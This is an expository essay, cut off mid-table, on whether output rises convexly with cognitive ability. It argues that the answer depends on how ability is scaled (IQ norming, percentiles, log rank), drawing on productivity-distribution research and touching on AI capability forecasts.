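# Is output convex in cognitive ability? How the answer depends on the scale of ability

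## The claim, and what it asks of a scale

Cognitive ability is the general capacity to reason, learn and solve problems. Psychologists usually measure it with intelligence quotient (IQ) tests. Economists, psychologists and people who write about artificial intelligence often hold that output is convex in this ability, meaning that each equal step in ability adds more output than the step before it. Output is what a person or system produces, counted in units that have their own meaning, such as papers, sales or problems solved. On this view, an excellent researcher outproduces a good one by far more than a fair researcher outproduces a poor one, even when the two gaps in ability are equal.

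Some of the evidence comes from administrative records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied these records, and their summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Men in the top percentile of earnings scored on average one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above men with median earnings, who in turn scored only about half a standard deviation above men in the bottom percentile. These figures show average ability at each level of earnings, the reverse of what is needed to test the claim. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) plotted the Finnish data both ways and found that the curve steepens near the top in each case. This is possible only because the curves show averages and ability doesn't determine earnings exactly. If it did, reversing the axes would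 turn a convex curve into a concave one. Terviö also cites work on patents, which are closer to output than earnings are. About 7% of men with the highest score on one subtest were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

If the claim holds, a small cognitive edge could give a person a large advantage over rivals, or an AI system a large advantage over people. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that computational limits will keep AI weak, makes this argument with an example from chess. Based on 2016 ratings, the best program would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. By contrast, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that hold one another back, so that as machines improve at the tasks they already do, further improvement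 speeds up progress less and less.

### Equal steps

If f(x) is the output of someone with ability x, the curve is convex when, for any fixed positive step h, the gain f(x + h) − f(x) grows as x rises. For example, if people at ability levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 wrote 2, 3, 5 and 9 papers, the gains would be 1, 2 and 4, so the curve would be convex. A concave curve has shrinking gains, and a straight line has constant ones. A smooth curve is convex where its second derivative f″(x), the rate at which the slope changes, is positive, and concave where f″(x) is negative.

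A straight line can be as steep as one likes, so steepness does not make a curve convex. The definition of convexity requires a step h of the same size at every point on the horizontal axis. Equal steps are easy to establish for papers, which anyone can count, but for ability someone has to show that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4.

### Scales and the changes they permit

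The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended up disagreeing about what "measurement" means. To resolve the disagreement, Stevens proposed defining measurement as any assignment of numbers to things by a rule, and distinguishing scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent. His lowest type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts. Numbers on the other three types carry progressively more information.

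| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted rescaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Monotone: x′ = h(x), for any strictly increasing h | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Affine: x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplication: x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length |

A mineral that scratches another gets the higher hardness number. The numbers show only this order, so squaring them all would lose no information. Temperature scales also have equal intervals, because thermometer makers mark off degrees by equal volumes of expansion. The zero and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, so Fahrenheit can be 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. It makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Length has equal intervals and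 a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful, in a technical sense, if no permitted rescaling can change whether it is true. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, stress that this has nothing to do with plausibility. That a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane is false in metres and equally false in feet, so it passes. They also show which comparisons an interval scale supports. Take two differences on such a scale and divide one by the other:

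(ax₁ + b − ax₂ − b) / (ax₃ + b − ax₄ − b) = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄)

An affine rescaling preserves statements like "this gap is twice that gap", because its constants cancel when one gap is divided by another. Other monotone rescalings can change the ratio. Suppose three people have abilities 1, 2 and 4, so that the upper gap is twice the lower. If we square each number, the upper gap becomes four times the lower. If we take logarithms instead, the gaps become equal.

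AI forecasts already rely on comparisons of this kind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system whose distance from the best humans is "2x greater" than the distance from the best humans to the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition has a fixed meaning only if ability is measured on an interval scale or a stronger one.

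Stevens listed scales of intelligence among the ordinal ones, though he added that they "try to approximate interval scales". Whether ability has real intervals to approximate is still disputed. Stevens thought that, strictly, psychologists should not compute means and standard deviations from ordinal data, because these are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. But he saw no good in banning a practice that often led to fruitful results. Unequal steps are a more serious problem for a claim of convexity than for a mean, because convexity is about the size of the steps.

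### Relabelling ability

An affine rescaling, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves convexity. If x′ = ax + b, the second derivative of output with respect to x′ is f″(x)/a², which has the same sign as f″(x) because a² is positive.

A monotone rescaling of ability can make a convex curve straight or concave. Suppose output is y = eˣ, where x is ability. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the outputs are about 1.0, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, with gains of 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7, so the curve is convex. Now give each person the label u = eˣ instead of x. Output becomes y = u, a straight line. If the label is v = e²ˣ instead, output is the square root of v. At v = 100, 200, 300 and 400 the outputs are 10.0, 14.1, 17.3 and 20.0, so equal steps in v bring falling gains and the curve is concave. Each person has the same rank and the same output in all three cases, and only the ability scale changes.

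The example is not special. Take any output curve f that is continuous and strictly increasing, and pick any continuous, strictly increasing function φ whose values cover the range of outputs. Give each ability level x the new label w for which φ(w) = f(x). Output as a function of w is then φ(w), so it has whatever shape φ has:

- φ(w) = w makes output linear in ability.
- φ(w) = w + eʷ makes it convex.
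- φ(w) = w − e⁻ʷ makes it concave.

All three functions run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every possible output has a label. Because f is strictly increasing, people of different ability get different labels, and because it is continuous, the new labels form an unbroken interval. Relabeling can change the shape of an S-shaped curve, convex at first and concave later, as easily as that of an exponential.

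This freedom also exists in Jones's model, where machine intelligence means productivity at the tasks machines perform. Suppose machines do 60% of research tasks, start out exactly as cost-effective as people, and face fairly strong bottlenecks (θ = −1 in his notation), and set the initial pace of progress at 1. Raising machine productivity from one unit to two lifts the pace by 0.47, and going from two units to three adds only 0.32, so returns per unit diminish. With the same parameters, successive doublings of productivity add 0.47, 0.57, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.60, so returns per doubling increase through the fourth doubling.

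A claim that output is convex in ability can still be meaningful, but it needs some operation or theory that makes one step in ability equal to another. Physicists have such a basis for temperature. If someone relabeled temperature by an exponential, they could object that the new degrees no longer matched equal expansions. For ability, the steps used in practice are mostly IQ points.

### How an IQ score gets its spacing

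The first IQ scores were quotients. *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*, by Lally, Valentine-French and Ramoo, gives the formula as mental age divided by chronological age, times 100. An 8-year-old who did as well as the average 10-year-old scored 10 ÷ 8 × 100 = 125, while a 10-year-old who did the same scored 100. The underlying unit was a year of average development, which has a meaning outside the test, but nobody had shown that the year from 4 to 5 adds as much ability as the year from 11 to 12. The formula breaks down for adults because test performance does not keep rising with age, so a mental age of 50 has no clear meaning. David Wechsler's 1939 test for adults instead compared people with others their own age, as most modern tests do.

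A modern IQ score takes four steps. The person first answers the items and gets a raw score. The test's makers have already given the same items to a large reference sample, a procedure called norming, so the raw score can be converted to a percentile p, the share of people of the same age who score lower. The percentile then becomes a standard score, z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve lying below z. Finally, IQ = 100 + 15z. Outscoring 50% of the sample gives an IQ of 100, outscoring 84.1% gives 115, and outscoring 97.7% gives 130. Real tests have more layers. OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence* describes the WISC-V, a children's test whose 14 subtests feed five indices and then a single full-scale score.

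The second step discards the spacing of the raw scores and keeps only their order. The third step puts a new spacing in, and takes it from the bell curve. If the makers gave extra points for the hardest items in a way that left everyone's rank unchanged, the raw gaps at the top would widen and no IQ score would move. Only the last step, multiplying by 15 and adding 100, is an affine rescaling, and it has no bearing on convexity. (Statisticians also use "standard score" for a raw score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. That operation is affine too, and it keeps whatever shape the raw scores had.)

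The bell shape of IQ is therefore a poor guide to how ability is distributed. Scoring a test in the way just described puts about 68% of the reference sample between 85 and 115, whatever the items are and however ability is distributed. Lally and colleagues write that studies show IQ follows a normal distribution, and OpenStax compares it with the distribution of height. But height has its own units, and its distribution could have turned out differently. When output is heavy-tailed, with very large values far more common than under a bell curve, the choice to space scores this way strongly affects the shape of the curve relating output to IQ.

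The norms also change. Scores on intelligence tests have risen by an average of about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so test makers periodically test a new sample and set its average to 100. Terviö found a similar change in the Finnish data. The Finnish military sorts conscripts' results into nine bands, each of the middle ones half a standard deviation wide. For years it kept the same borders while the men's performance slowly rose, then apparently redrew them in 1996. The average band fell from 5.87 to 5.17 between one test year and the next, although the mean raw score on every subtest was still rising.

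Stevens seems to have been unsure where such scores belong. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his 1959 classification, which lists raw test scores and the hardness of minerals under ordinal scales, and Celsius temperature and "Standard scores(?)" under interval scales. His doubt was justified. A normed z has equal intervals if ability itself follows a bell curve in the reference population, but norming cannot test that condition, because it produces a bell curve from any finely graded test that puts people in order.

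## How bell-curve norming makes heavy-tailed output look convex

Norming fixes the distribution of ability scores in advance. If output depended only on ability and always rose with it, the distribution of output would then determine the whole curve relating the two. Each person would have the same rank in output as in ability, so one could find the output for any score by looking up the score's percentile on the bell curve and reading off the output at the same percentile.

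Let F(y) be the share of people who produce y or less, and let F⁻¹(p) be the output at percentile p. Someone at standard score z outscores a share Φ(z) of the population, so their output is

y(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

This is the matching rule. The bell curve comes from the test makers and F comes from records of output. The rule doesn't depend on a theory of how ability produces output.

### Output distributions and the curves they imply

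If output follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the matching rule gives a straight line, y = μ + σz. If output is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, so ln y = μ + σz, where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of ln y. Then y = exp(μ + σz), and each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies output by the same factor, exp(σ).

A Pareto distribution, also called a power law, has a heavier tail still. The share of people who produce more than y is y^(−α), for y of 1 or more. With α = 2, one person in 100 produces more than 10 units and one in 10,000 produces more than 100. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Since the share of people above standard score z is 1 − Φ(z), we can set the two shares equal and solve for y:

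y(z) = (1 − Φ(z))^(−1/α)

The table also includes the exponential distribution, which has a much lighter tail. There the share producing more than y is e^(−y).

| z | IQ | Exponential output | Lognormal output (μ = 0, σ = 1) | Pareto output (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 115 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 130 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 145 | 6.6 | 20 | 27 |
| 4 | 160 | 10.4 | 55 | 178 |

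All three curves are convex. With Pareto output, the step from IQ 100 to 115 adds about 1 unit and the step from 145 to 160 adds about 150. But if the test makers had spaced their scores to follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the values in the last column would form a straight line when plotted against score.

At standard score z, the slope of the curve is φ(z)/f(y(z)), where φ is the density of the bell curve and f is the density of output. Each density measures how closely people are packed at that point of the scale. Towards the top, people thin out on both scales. The curve is convex there if, as z rises, the density of output falls by a larger proportion than the density of the bell curve.

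In 1964 the statistician Willem van Zwet used this idea to define a general ordering of distributions, the convex transform order. One distribution exceeds another in this order if matching percentiles from the second to the first gives a convex curve. So under the matching rule, output is convex in a normed score over the whole range exactly when the distribution of output exceeds the bell curve in this order. The exponential, lognormal and Pareto distributions all exceed it.

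Output with a heavy upper tail can still fail this condition. The tail makes output outgrow every straight line, so the curve has to steepen somewhere in the upper range, but lower down it can have any rising shape. For example, traders' yearly results may include rare huge losses as well as rare huge gains. If the results follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and heavy-tailed, traders at z = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 make −4.5, −1.3, 0, 1.3 and 4.5. The increases between them are 3.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 3.2, so the curve is concave below the middle and convex above it.

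### How heavy the tail of output is

Some of the oldest evidence on how output is distributed comes from the statistician Alfred Lotka, who in 1926 counted papers by chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916 and contributions by physicists listed in a historical handbook. He found that the number of people with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one paper, and that about 60% of authors had only one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*).

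If the number of authors with exactly n papers is proportional to 1/n², the share with more than n papers falls roughly as 1/n, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1, heavier than the one in the table. When authors are ranked among themselves, the matching rule gives 1, 4, 27 and 450 papers at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The curve is flat across the lowest 60% of authors, who all have one paper, and then climbs in steps.

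The inverse-square rule predicts too many very prolific authors. It implies that about a dozen of Lotka's 6,891 chemists should have written more than 346 papers, but the most prolific wrote 346. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the chemistry data with a cutoff, a factor that halves the expected number of authors for every 40 or so additional papers. The new curve fits significantly better, though he warns that in a sample this large even small differences between distributions can look decisive. Both curves differ most from the data for authors with one paper, so the overall fit reveals little about the tail. The cutoff seems too severe for the most prolific chemist, since it implies that an author with 346 papers would appear in only about one such sample in ninety.

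In 1957, William Shockley studied publications and patents at several large research laboratories and found that scientists' output was roughly lognormally distributed. His explanation was that a scientist has to do eight things to publish a paper: find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up, benefit from criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. If output is the product of these eight factors, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 25 times as much. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so output tends towards a lognormal distribution. Several of the factors, such as persistence, are not cognitive abilities in the usual sense.

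In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and fitted both a bell curve and a Pareto distribution to each sample. The Pareto distribution fitted better in 186 of them. Among 25,006 authors in leading agriculture journals, a bell curve with the observed mean and standard deviation would put about 35 people at ten or more articles, but 460 had published that many. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it would put 5 above ten nominations, but 64 had more than ten.

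These counts reflect opportunity as well as talent. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that the Pareto distribution also fitted better for all 17 measures of bad performance in sport they examined, including fielding errors in baseball and yellow cards in football. A player who stays in the team for years has more chances both to score and to make mistakes. To remove the effect of long careers, they compared players within single teams and seasons. The Pareto distribution still fitted better in 84 of 94 comparisons of good performance and 52 of 67 of bad performance, although these samples were small.

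Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that extreme departures from a bell curve are often artifacts of how performance is measured. They argued that a measure should, among other things, cover the full range of performers, compare people in similar jobs, add up several behaviors and apply to a limited period. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and simulations, measures that came closer to these standards fitted a bell curve better. The agriculture sample does not meet the first standard because it includes only people who had published at least one article in a top journal.

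A later reanalysis did not fully support either side. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, which included bank tellers, typists and call center staff as well as researchers and athletes.

| Best description of the sample | Samples |
|---|---|
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 113 |
| Exponential | 58 |
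| Lognormal | 13 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 11 |
| Weibull | 8 |
| Pure power law | 5 |
| Undetermined | 21 |

The counts make the labels look more certain than they are. Comparing fit directly left about 59% of the samples without a winner, and most of these got their label from a rule that selects the less flexible of two surviving shapes. For the agriculture authors, a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both survived, and the rule selected the power law with a cutoff. Joo and colleagues defend the rule with simulated data, where the full procedure identified the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the rule.

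But the choice among the skewed shapes matters little for convexity. A pure power law, a power law with a cutoff, a lognormal and an exponential distribution all exceed the bell curve in van Zwet's order. Together they account for 189 of the 229 samples, or 83%. If ability determined output in these groups, output would be convex in a score normed within the group, though the curve would bend much less for the exponential samples than for the few pure power-law samples. The exceptions are mostly in routine work. Of eight samples of bank tellers, four followed a bell curve, two followed a Weibull distribution, and two remained undetermined.

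The group within which ability is normed affects the shape of the curve. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes a key demonstration by Beck and colleagues, using samples taken only from the upper tail of a bell curve. Such a sample is skewed even though the whole population is not. Suppose that only people above z = 2 become researchers, and that each produces z − 2 units, so output is a straight line in ability. If we rank the researchers among themselves and norm their scores to a new bell curve, those at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the new scale produce 0.28, 0.69, 1.28 and 2.01 units. The curve has become convex because the reference population changed. The matching rule can therefore yield a curve in ordinary IQ points only if we use the actual IQ distribution of the group whose output we counted.

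### Pigou's puzzle

A century ago, Arthur Pigou asked in *The Economics of Welfare* why incomes are so skewed if people's capacities follow a bell curve. He attributed the skew to inherited property and to the division of workers into separate groups, such as manual and mental workers. The economist Hans Staehle and the psychologist Cyril Burt took up the question in 1943. Burt argued that unequal incomes were largely an indirect effect of unequal innate intelligence. If intelligence follows a bell curve, that view requires income to rise convexly with it.

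Test makers impose the bell curve on normed scores, so its presence there gives no reason to expect incomes to follow one too. For these scores, that leaves less to explain than Pigou supposed. But anyone who thinks ability itself, measured in its own equal units, follows a bell curve still has to explain why incomes don't.

Abilities spread out in the tail of a bell curve, but this does not by itself explain why incomes are skewed. Smith (2026) offers it as a first attempt at an explanation in *Luck Run Amok*. On a scale with a mean of 100, the middle 10% of people lie between 98 and 102, whereas the 90th percentile is at 119 and the 99.9th at 146. But the lower tail spreads out in the same way, so if pay rose linearly with ability, incomes would still be symmetric. Some further mechanism has to stretch the top more than the bottom.

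*A Partial Survey of the Theory of Income Size Distribution* (Reder, 1969) describes two such mechanisms. One is the scale of operations. Employers gain most by putting their best people in charge of the most valuable resources, so a small difference in skill is worth more at the top. The other is the sensitivity of the job, meaning how much the result depends on the worker's skill. A bank teller handles a lot of money, but beyond a basic level, extra aptitude adds almost nothing. This fits the unskewed output of the tellers in Joo and colleagues' data.

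Reder illustrates sensitivity with British lawyers in the 1950s. Barristers argued cases in court and solicitors mostly did not, though the cases they handled were of roughly similar value. The best-paid quarter of barristers earned at least 193% of their profession's median, and the best-paid tenth at least 358%. The figures for solicitors were 155% and 235%. If we treat earnings as a measure of output and assume that ability alone determined them, the matching rule gives a curve of earnings against ability for each profession. Earnings in both professions fit a lognormal distribution well, with σ close to 1 for barristers and about 0.66 for solicitors. An extra standard deviation of ability within the profession would then multiply a barrister's earnings by about 2.7 and a solicitor's by about 1.9.

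*Distribution of Ability and Earnings in a Hierarchical Job Assignment Model* (Costrell and Loury, 2004) shows how sorting people into jobs can make wages convex in ability. In the simplest version of its model, firms must fill two jobs in fixed proportions. A worker's direct output is ability times a factor that is larger in one job, and the abler workers get that job. Suppose half the workers go to each job, the factors are 1 and 3, and ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competition then sets wages of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 2.5 at abilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The wage curve has a kink at ability 0.5, the boundary between the two jobs.

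Norming cannot cause this kink, because the model measures ability by what it adds to output within a job. But the earnings curve also depends on other workers. The least able workers earn something because hiring one lets the firm promote others to the more sensitive job. If the ability of the worker on the border between the jobs rises, the least able workers earn more and the most able earn less. A person's earnings can therefore change while their own ability and the technology stay the same, which is a reason to be cautious about treating earnings as a measure of output.

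### When ability explains only part of output

The matching rule assumes that ability alone determines output. But effort, health, colleagues and luck also matter, and people with the same score produce very different amounts. A claim of convexity must therefore be about average output at each score, and the curve of these averages can have a very different shape from the matched curve.

Suppose output is lognormal and the correlation between z and the logarithm of output is ρ. We can write

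ln y = μ + σ(ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · e)

where e stands for everything other than ability, follows a standard bell curve and is independent of z. Averaging over e gives

mean output at z = exp(μ + σ²(1 − ρ²)/2) × exp(ρσz)

Only the last factor depends on ability, so each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies mean output by exp(ρσ). With σ = 1, the multiplier is 2.72 if ρ = 1 and 1.35 if ρ = 0.3. At three standard deviations above the mean, average output is about 20 times its level at z = 0 if ρ = 1, and about 2.5 times if ρ = 0.3. If ρ = 0, ability makes no difference. The distribution of output is the same in all three cases, because the two coefficients in the formula always give the same total variance. We therefore can't tell the cases apart from output data without ability scores.

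In Finland and Norway, top-percentile earners were one standard deviation above median earners in ability, which suggests a value of ρ nearer the low end. The model predicts a gap of about 2.67 × ρ, so ρ would be about 0.37. The model is only a rough guide, because it also predicts a gap of one standard deviation between the median and the bottom percentile, and the actual gap was about half that.

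The lognormal model still gives an at least slightly convex curve whenever ρ is above zero, but some other models give no convexity. Suppose each person's output is 10 + 2z plus a windfall, and windfalls follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, regardless of ability. One person in 10,000 gets a windfall of more than 100 units, so output is heavy-tailed. The average windfall is 2, so mean output at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 12, 14, 16 and 18, which is a straight line. In general, if y = a + bz + L, where L is luck with a finite mean that does not depend on z, mean output is a + bz plus the mean of L, however heavy the tail of L.

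Multiplying by luck instead of adding it does not make mean output convex either. If y = (10 + 2z) × L, with the same distribution of L, mean output is 20 + 4z. Abler people now get larger windfalls on average, but each step in ability still adds the same amount to mean output. If y = eᶻ × L, mean output is convex, but only because eᶻ is already convex. So even when ability scores follow a perfect bell curve, heavy-tailed output does not make the average curve convex by construction. That argument works only if the tail comes from ability itself.

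Joo and colleagues match each shape of output distribution to a process that could produce it. In their scheme, a pure power law comes from rare, unpredictable leaps in output, and a lognormal distribution comes from feedback, where past success leads to more success. Exponential tails, including power laws with a cutoff, come from differences in the steady rate at which people accumulate results. Exponential tails described 75% of their samples, so they conclude that steady differences between people matter most. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation, but different processes can produce the same shape, and a steady rate of output may reflect diligence or good equipment as much as intelligence.

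A more direct approach is to ask how much of the spread could have been predicted. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review written for people deciding whom to hire or fund, first examines how much performance varied in completed work, and then how much it varies in forecasts made beforehand with the best available methods. The second question is the relevant one for the convexity claim, with a test score as the forecast, because the claim is about the average output of everyone with a given score, including those whose work came to nothing.

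### Linear findings in ordinary jobs

Psychologists who study hiring have long reported that job performance rises with test scores in a straight line. Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of Ability-Performance Relationships*, checked this in 174 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test the US Employment Service used to match people with jobs. They found curved relations about as often as chance would produce them. This seems to contradict the claim that output is convex in ability.

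But the studies mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and a rating scale has no natural units either. O'Boyle and Aguinis left such ratings out of their samples because employers and researchers often push them towards a bell curve. They cite studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which researchers made raters spread their ratings in roughly a bell curve. Some firms also train raters to avoid giving too many high or low marks, or adjust the ratings afterwards. If ability scores and ratings both follow bell curves, and ability fully determines the rating, the matching rule gives a straight line. If the correlation is imperfect, the average rating still follows a straight line as the ability score rises, provided the two jointly follow the standard two-variable bell curve. Norming can therefore make a relation look linear as well as convex.

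Ratings are probably not the whole explanation, because in many jobs even a direct count of output would look almost linear. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, a review of research on hiring, averages results from studies that measured or counted workers' output. The standard deviation of output was 19% of the mean in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones. Suppose output in the least skilled group is lognormal, which makes σ about 0.19, and its correlation with ability is 0.3. The four one-unit steps from z = −2 to z = 2 then add 5.2%, 5.5%, 5.8% and 6.1% of mean output at z = 0. The curve is convex, but a study of a few hundred workers would have almost no chance of detecting the bend.

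Larger samples do show some steepening. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* used four large data sets from colleges and workplaces to test whether ability stops mattering beyond a certain level. In all four, performance rose with ability throughout the range, and the relation was often stronger at the top than at the bottom. This is evidence against a ceiling, however the scores are spaced. The steepening is harder to interpret when performance is measured by grades or ratings, because spacing either scale differently could remove it.

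## Ability as a percentile or a rank

A test maker can leave out the bell curve, stop at the percentile p and treat each percentile point as an equal step in ability. If ability alone determines output, as the matching rule assumes, output at percentile p is

y(p) = F⁻¹(p)

Statisticians call this the quantile function of output.

### Where the percentile curve bends

The share of people who produce y(p) or less is p, so F(y(p)) = p. Differentiating both sides with respect to p gives f(y(p)) × y′(p) = 1, where f is the density of output. The slope is therefore

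y′(p) = 1/f(y(p))

Every percentile point contains the same number of people, so a point covers a narrower range of output where more people have similar output. The curve of output against percentile is therefore steep where people are sparse and flattens as they become more concentrated, until it is almost flat. The statistician John Tukey called the slope of this curve the "sparsity index" in 1965, according to *The Shapes of Things to Come* (2016).

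The curve is convex where the density falls as output rises, and concave where the density rises. If the distribution has a single peak, or mode, the curve is concave below the mode and convex above it. Zobel and Munk (2026) showed the converse in *Quantile characterization of univariate unimodality*. If the curve is concave up to some percentile and convex from there on, with no jump where the parts meet, the distribution has a single peak. The no-jump condition is necessary. Suppose half the people in a trade have outputs spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other half between 1.5 and 2. The curve is then straight on either side of the median, and a straight line counts as both concave and convex. But the curve jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at the median, and the distribution has two peaks.

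When output follows a bell curve, it looks convex in the upper half of a percentile scale, because workers cluster near the median and thin out toward the top. Suppose workers produce 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Those at the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles produce 100, 105.1, 110.5, 116.8 and 125.6 units, so each step of ten percentiles adds more than the last (5.1, 5.4, 6.3 and 8.8 units). Going from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds another 20.9. On a scale of standard scores, the same workers' output rises in a straight line, by 20 units per standard deviation.

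Below the median, each percentile adds less output than the one before, so the curve is concave. The lowest percentiles of a broad population may include people who can barely do a task at all. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports its researchers' impression that such people are usually the low end of a distribution that extends up to world champions, rather than isolated outliers. If most people are in the middle of that distribution, output rises steeply through the first few percentiles.

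Percentiles can therefore remove convexity as well as create it. Lognormal output with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is convex in standard scores over the whole range, but it is concave in percentiles up to the 16th, which is the mode of the distribution. Exponential and Pareto densities fall from the minimum onward, so output with either distribution is convex in percentiles throughout. Output is linear in percentiles only if it is uniformly distributed.

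### Tenfold steps in rank

In a field of N people, someone at percentile p has a rank of about N(1 − p). On a log-rank scale, each tenfold improvement in rank is an equal step, so moving from 1,000th to 100th counts the same as moving from 100th to 10th. Ability on this scale is r = −log₁₀(1 − p). The table shows three kinds of output on both scales.

| Percentile | Log rank r | Bell-shaped output (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential output | Pareto output (α = 2) |
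|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 99.9 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 99.99 | 4 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 100 |

When ability is measured in percentiles, the rows are 9, 0.9 and 0.09 points apart, and all three kinds of output are convex. Pareto output rises by 0.76 units per point between the 90th and 99th percentiles and by 24 units per point between the 99th and 99.9th, which is about 32 times as steep. Bell-shaped output becomes about seven times as steep between the same two intervals.

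The rows are equal steps in log rank. On this scale, bell-shaped output is concave, exponential output is a straight line, and Pareto output is still convex, because each tenfold rise in rank multiplies it by 10^(1/α), or 3.2. Joo and colleagues found exponential tails in many groups. If output in those groups depended only on ability, it would be convex in a normed score but close to a straight line in log rank far up the tail.

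The multiplier for real data depends on where the tail begins. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) fits straight lines to workers' log rank against their log quality, a standard check for a Pareto distribution. For workers outside the top group, the line through all the data gives α = 2.06, so a tenfold rise in rank would triple quality. The lowest-ranked workers fit this line badly. Excluding them gives a much better fit and raises α to 3.40, so a tenfold rise in rank only doubles quality. The cutoff for the better fit is close to the median, so this change comes from dropping nearly half the workers.

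Chess ratings have an upper tail heavier than a bell curve's but lighter than an exponential one. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, fitted a model to the ratings of all 15,424 active players rated 2100 or more in January 2026. In this model, the rating of the best of n players grows roughly as (ln n)^a, where a = 0.5 gives the tail of a bell curve and a = 1 an exponential tail. He estimated a at 0.69 for men and, less precisely, at 0.61 for women. Near the top, the same ratings therefore rise convexly with a normed score but concavely with log rank.

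### Who is in the ranking, and where the test stops

A person's percentile or rank depends on who else is being ranked. Someone at the 99th percentile of ability among all adults may be at the 50th among mathematicians. If people with higher ability join the profession, that person's percentile among mathematicians falls, even though their own ability and output stay the same.

How much this affects convexity depends on how the group forms. Suppose a profession admits exactly the people above percentile c of the population, with percentiles written as fractions. Someone at population percentile p is then at percentile (p − c)/(1 − c) within the profession. This is an affine rescaling, so a convex curve stays convex, and a tenfold improvement in rank is still tenfold. Bell-curve norming is less stable. In the earlier example, renorming researchers among themselves turned a straight line into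 a convex curve.

But few professions have such a sharp cutoff. Suppose instead that a person's chance of joining is proportional to their population percentile. The share of the profession below population percentile p (as a fraction) is then p², so people at the 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles of the population are at the 25th, 36th and 49th within the profession. If output rises linearly with population percentile, it rises with the square root of percentile within the profession, which is a concave relationship.

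Test ceilings are a separate problem, because everyone who answers every item correctly gets the same score, however much they differ. Suppose one person in 1,000 does so. With Pareto output and α = 2, these people all produce at least 32 units, but half of them produce more than 45 and one in 100 produces more than 316. A graph of output against test score shows them as a single point at their average of 63, so it can't show whether the curve keeps steepening among them. The Finnish figure for inventors has the same limitation, since the 7% is an average over everyone with the highest score on the subtest. Spacing the scores differently cannot help, because the test does not rank these people.

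### Past the best human

No person can rank higher than first, so forecasters who want to place an AI system above everyone have to extend the ranking to imaginary people. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two ways to do this.

His rank model measures ability by log rank within a profession. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is one step, and so is going from 10th to first. A system one step beyond the best engineer would be as good as the best engineer across ten Earths, and a system two steps beyond would be as good as the best across 100.

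In his standard-deviation model, he assumes that ability within the profession follows a bell curve and treats each standard deviation as an equal step. His example is a profession of 2 million people. The table gives the ranks and how much each step improves them.

| Standard deviations above the median | Rank among 2 million | Improvement over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
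| 1 | 317,000 | 3-fold |
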